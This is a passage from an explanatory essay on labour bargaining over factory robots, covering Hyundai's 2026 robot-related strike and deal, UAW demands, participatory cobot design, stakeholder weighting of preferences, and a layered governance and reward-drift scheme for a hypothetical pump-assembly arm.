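The union also demanded a fixed monthly salary in place of hourly pay. It apparently believed that this would keep wages from falling if robots shortened working hours, according to Financial News' *Labor-Management Conflict Risks for the Export Powerhouses of Semiconductors and Automobiles* (2026), an editorial critical of the strike plan. At the pump bench, when orders are short and the fast setting finishes them half an hour early, a worker on hourly pay loses €10, while a worker on a fixed salary gains half an hour of rest. How the firm pays workers can therefore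 change which setting they prefer, and so what a robot would learn from their choices.

On 24 June, 92% of the Hyundai union members who voted backed a strike, which was 86.65% of all members. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, describes this as the first time robots were part of the dispute, with workers wanting a say in how automation is introduced on the production line. But the vote is poor evidence of how strongly members felt about robots, because it covered all the union's demands. Members had never voted down a strike at Hyundai, and 90.9% of voters had backed one the year before, according to Herald Business. In 2023 and 2024 the union won the right to strike but didn't strike.

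Hyundai and its union made some progress on technology before the strikes began. In early July they were close to a special accord to consult the union on matters ranging from the introduction of AI to the running of electric-car plants, according to 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026). Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) reports that they also agreed to commission a study of monthly salaries, after which a joint task force would discuss when and how to introduce them. At that point Hyundai had not decided whether to use humanoid robots at its Korean plants.

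Workers first walked out on 13 July. By 21 August, when the union held its first full-day strike in ten years, they had walked out 15 times for a total of 60 hours. Both daily shifts took part, so the production lines stopped for about 120 hours. Industry estimates put the loss at 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Strikers lost pay, and the stoppages hurt parts suppliers.

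Accounts differ on how much the robots contributed to the strikes. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, calls new technology one of the key issues that delayed a deal. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) attributes the strikes to disputes over bonuses, the retirement age and dismissed union members.

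### What the union asked for and what it won

Hyundai and the union reached a tentative agreement on 25 August:

| Issue | What the union sought | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | No new-technology robots without its agreement | Information on new projects and a promise to respond to changes jointly |
| Jobs | Guaranteed employment and working conditions | 500 new production workers by 2028, and talks about employment when new businesses start |
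| Pay system | Fixed monthly salaries | A study, then a joint task force |
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |
| Performance bonus | 30% of the previous year's net profit | 400% of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won |
| Regular bonus | 800% instead of 750% | Postponed to the 2027 talks |
| Retirement age | Up to 65 instead of 60 | 65 if the law changes |

The strikes led Hyundai to raise its pay offer a little. The company had earlier offered an 89,000 won rise in base pay and a bonus of 350% plus 10 million won, according to The Investor. The final rise in base pay was 11,000 won higher, which closed about 18% of the 60,600 won gap between that offer and the union's demand. Hyundai also dropped its claims on union assets over damages from past union activity.

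Hyundai Motor's union asked that robots require its consent, but it won only information and a vague commitment to consult on jobs. The two sides agreed to "discuss matters related to employment" when rolling out new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), a Reuters report by journalists who had seen the text. The union also accepted that robotics and AI were essential to the company's future, which will make it harder to argue later that Hyundai should do without them.

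권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, describe the deal as close to trading the pace of automation for job security. But the security is modest, because the 500 new jobs equal about 1.3% of the union's membership and hiring new people doesn't guarantee that current workers will keep their jobs.

In the ratification vote on 31 August, 19,183 of the 31,166 members who voted (61.55%) approved the deal and 11,914 rejected it (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*). Those who approved made up 48.4% of all union members. Since members could only accept or reject the package as a whole, some who voted no may have been content with the robot clause but wanted a larger bonus.

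None of the reported terms covers how fast a robot may work beside a person, how much strain it may cause or whose feedback it learns from. The dispute was about whether robots would come and what would happen to people's jobs, and the first Atlas robots will work in Georgia, not at the union's plants. The right to information could still be useful if Hyundai later brings robots to the Korean lines, because the union will need to know what they have been trained to maximise before it can bargain over that.

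Hyundai and its workers can make more detailed decisions together. Just after the strike vote, a joint Employment Stability Committee met two days in a row to discuss staffing for the rebuilding of part of the Ulsan factory, and the two sides agreed the next day, according to Herald Business. They had already settled the broad plan in agreements from 2022 and 2025. A standing committee considering a specific plan may be a better place to negotiate a robot's settings than an annual wage dispute.

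### What the American car workers want

The United Auto Workers (UAW), the main union at the three big Detroit carmakers, has also made robots a priority. At its June 2026 convention, its president, Shawn Fain, called AI and humanoid robots a "profound threat". Protections against automation are due to be central to its next round of bargaining with the carmakers, in 2028, according to the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*.

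The UAW wants workers to share the gains from higher productivity and guarantees that new technology won't just mean fewer jobs, according to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs*. General Motors has about 50 cobots at its Factory ZERO plant in Detroit and says they improve safety, flexibility and efficiency. It also recently laid off more than 1,000 workers connected with electric-car production. The timing helps explain workers' suspicion, but doesn't show that the cobots caused the layoffs.

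Sharing the gains could change what people want from a robot. At the pump bench, the fast setting's 32 extra pumps earn the firm €160 a shift. If the worker would accept that pace for €15, the firm could get their agreement with less than a tenth of the gain. The two would no longer disagree about the setting, but the fast pace would strain the worker's shoulder as much as it would without the payment.

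Workers with guaranteed jobs have less reason to hide a preference for the gentle setting while the robot is learning, although the guarantee itself doesn't slow the arm. A firm that wants accurate preference data might therefore have to provide job security first.

### Designing the robot's job with workers

Unions usually negotiate after a firm has chosen its robots. In participatory design, workers help decide what a robot is for and how it should behave.

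*Designing Interaction Interface for Supportive Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes how researchers asked employees at Hankamp Gears, a small Dutch manufacturer that already had several cobots, what they would like a robot to do. At an online workshop in June 2021, three employees watched videos of different robots, sketched where one would help in their own work, and passed the drawings round for colleagues to improve. They gave top priority to a robot that would hold heavy, sharp-edged gears while a worker removed the rough edges. They also drew a robot that packed and labelled gears and one that fetched products or coffee.

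At a second workshop in November 2022, two groups of three acted out the job, with one person playing the worker and another the robot. They wanted the robot to move to a position comfortable for someone of the worker's height and then leave the worker in charge. The worker would start, stop and turn the gear with buttons or foot pedals. People at the company already knew how to use pedals, and pedals leave both hands free for the tool.

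At the other Dutch firms in the study by Wolffgramm and colleagues, managers chose to have cobots mainly run large batches alone. The gear workers instead asked for help with the heaviest part of the job and kept the skilled part. They also asked for direct control over timing, as the laboratory experiments on pace would suggest. Workers can use the pedals to signal when they are ready, so the robot doesn't need to learn this.

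The groups were very small and all the participants were men. A company contact recruited them and sat in on the workshops, so they may have been reluctant to criticise the firm in front of this colleague. The pedals also control only the next gear, not how many gears the firm expects by the end of the shift, and a worker with a high target will press them quickly.

Workers can also question whether the job needs a robot. At KLM, the Dutch airline, Mol and colleagues showed engine repair workers a cobot for smoothing damaged fan blades. The workers' feedback led to two designs, which the team began to prototype on the spot. One was a cobot that could adjust to each worker's way of doing the job. The other was a cheaper mechanical device for a single type of blade, which people with no knowledge of robotics could help design. At the pump bench, a tilted tray at elbow height might likewise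 remove some of the strain without a robot arm. A preference-learning robot would never find that option, because it can only compare movements it can make.

### Letting people set the weights

Co-design workshops can settle the controls, but someone still has to decide how much each group's preferences count. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues asked the people affected. A charity in Pittsburgh needed an algorithm to help choose which organisation should receive each food donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff built models of their preferences by comparing pairs of options or writing rules. For each donation, each model's output counted as its builder's vote. Participants also said how much weight each group's votes should have.

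The pump maker could do the same by asking each group to propose weights and averaging the answers:

| Proposal from | Workers' weight | Supervisor's weight | Owner's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Supervisor | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Owner | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Average | 33% | 27% | 40% |

With the invented utilities from the earlier example, the average weights give the medium pace 0.66 and the fast pace 0.61, so the arm runs at the medium pace. But if the owner proposed a weight of 100% for themselves, their average weight would rise to 50%, and the fast pace would beat the medium pace by 0.66 to 0.61. People can exaggerate about weights just as they can about speeds. Somebody also has to decide whether to count the three proposals equally.

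This method is harder to use in a factory than in a charity. The food donors, volunteers and recipients had different priorities, but none of these groups employed the others. A pump worker would have to propose giving workers' preferences a weight of 60% in front of the person who decides on promotions. The workers would probably need a representative to make the proposal for them, or a secret ballot.

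### Four layers for the pump bench

No single institution suits every decision about the arm. A law can't specify where it should hold out a pump housing, and a worker with a dial can't renegotiate the daily target. The pump maker could divide the decisions into four layers:

| Who decides | What they decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Limits that nobody in the firm may cross | Strain score of 4 at most, so at least 58 seconds per pump |
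| Firm and workers' representatives | The weights, the data the firm keeps, and who may change either | One point of strain is worth 3 seconds (w = 3) |
| Supervisor | The day's pace within the agreed range | 58 to 60 seconds per pump |
| Worker | Pauses and adjustments during the shift | Up to 15 minutes of delay, with no reason needed |

Current law sets no such numerical limit on strain, so for now the agreement would have to include one. The rest of the design doesn't depend on a new law.

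With w at 3, the arm defaults to 60 seconds per pump. If the testing station is short of pumps, the supervisor can order 58 seconds, which yields 465 pumps a shift. If the worker then uses the full 15 minutes of delay, the bench still makes 450. The supervisor can therefore promise the next station at least 450 pumps a shift, while the worker keeps some real control over pace.

The agreement would need to bar supervisors from seeing figures on each worker's use of the 15-minute delay. If the firm records who uses the delay and brings it up at annual reviews, workers will soon stop using it.

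Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec divide control over chatbots in a similar way. The AI developer sets limits, the business that deploys the model can customise it within them, and users can adjust it further where the business allows. Some protections for users apply regardless of what the business wants. For example, a shop can restrict its chatbot to questions about orders but shouldn't be able to make it work against customers' interests. Similarly, a cobot supplier could let the firm choose the arm's speed but not let it disable the worker's pause button.

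The developer, however, writes the chatbot rules without negotiating them, and neither businesses nor users have a vote. This may not matter much, because a customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can usually telephone or go elsewhere. The pump worker would have to change jobs to avoid the arm, and so has a much stronger claim to help write its rules.

### Cost and small firms

The owner will probably object that the arm will no longer pay for itself. In its business case, the pump maker assumed 480 pumps a shift and a two-year payback. At 58 seconds per pump, the bench makes only 15 more pumps a shift than people build by hand. That extra output is worth €16,500 a year, so the €66,000 cell takes four years to pay for itself. It takes about eight years if workers use half of their allowed delay on average, and the extra output disappears if they use all of it.

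Some owners would reasonably decide not to buy the robot on those terms. Others might count savings on sick leave and recruitment, or offer workers a share of the gains for not using the delay, though such an offer would also encourage people to work through pain. The negotiation is cheap by comparison, since ten hours of meetings for ten people at €20 an hour would cost €2,000.

In small firms, workers may have nobody to negotiate for them. Even in Germany, employees have to organise a works council themselves, and most small firms don't have one. Hyundai's union could halt production of 460 cars an hour, whereas eight pump workers who annoy the owner may mainly risk their own jobs. If workers had no representatives, the owner would write the agreement alone, and the second layer would become another management decision.

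A supplier could partly fill the gap by selling the arm with a pause button that the owner can't switch off and a default weight on strain that the owner can change only by notifying the workers. An industry-wide agreement between unions and employers could set such defaults for many small firms at once. Either would be cruder than a local agreement, since the people setting the defaults wouldn't know about this bench's slippery housings. But workers would at least be told about a change and could object to it.

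### When workers disagree and the robot keeps learning

Workers can still disagree when someone represents them. At Hyundai, more than a third of voters rejected the deal that now covers them. At the pump bench, a representative who likes the fast pace could, in good faith, agree to one that makes a colleague uncomfortable. The layered design reduces this risk by leaving as much as possible to the person who is working. If the supervisor doesn't need a particular pace, the early-shift worker can run the arm at 60 seconds and the late-shift worker at 58, and neither has to win a vote. Two people who use the arm at the same time still need one of the rules for combining preferences, and the agreement should name that rule before a dispute starts.

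Continued learning creates a subtler problem, because the arm's behaviour can change while the agreed weights stay the same. Suppose the supplier updates the camera software, and the new version scores the fast setting at 3.5 for strain instead of 5, even though the worker's posture is as bad as before. The gentle setting still scores 3. With w still at 3, the reward for the fast setting is now −56 − 10.5 = −66.5, against −60 − 9 = −69 for the gentle one. The arm would switch to the fast setting, and the strain limit of 4 wouldn't prevent it.

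The agreement therefore has to cover how the firm measures strain as well as how much weight strain gets. It could require the workers' approval for any change to the scoring software, and require a person to check the camera's scores against a worksheet twice a year. It should also limit the pace directly by setting a minimum number of seconds per pump, so that the limit holds even if the strain score is wrong.

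To catch slow changes, the firm could compare the arm's average pace with its pace on the day of signing and reopen talks if they differ by more than a second. An arm that gets a tenth of a second faster each week would exceed that limit within three months. If the firm compared each month only with the one before, the difference would always be under half a second, and the arm could keep speeding up without triggering new talks.
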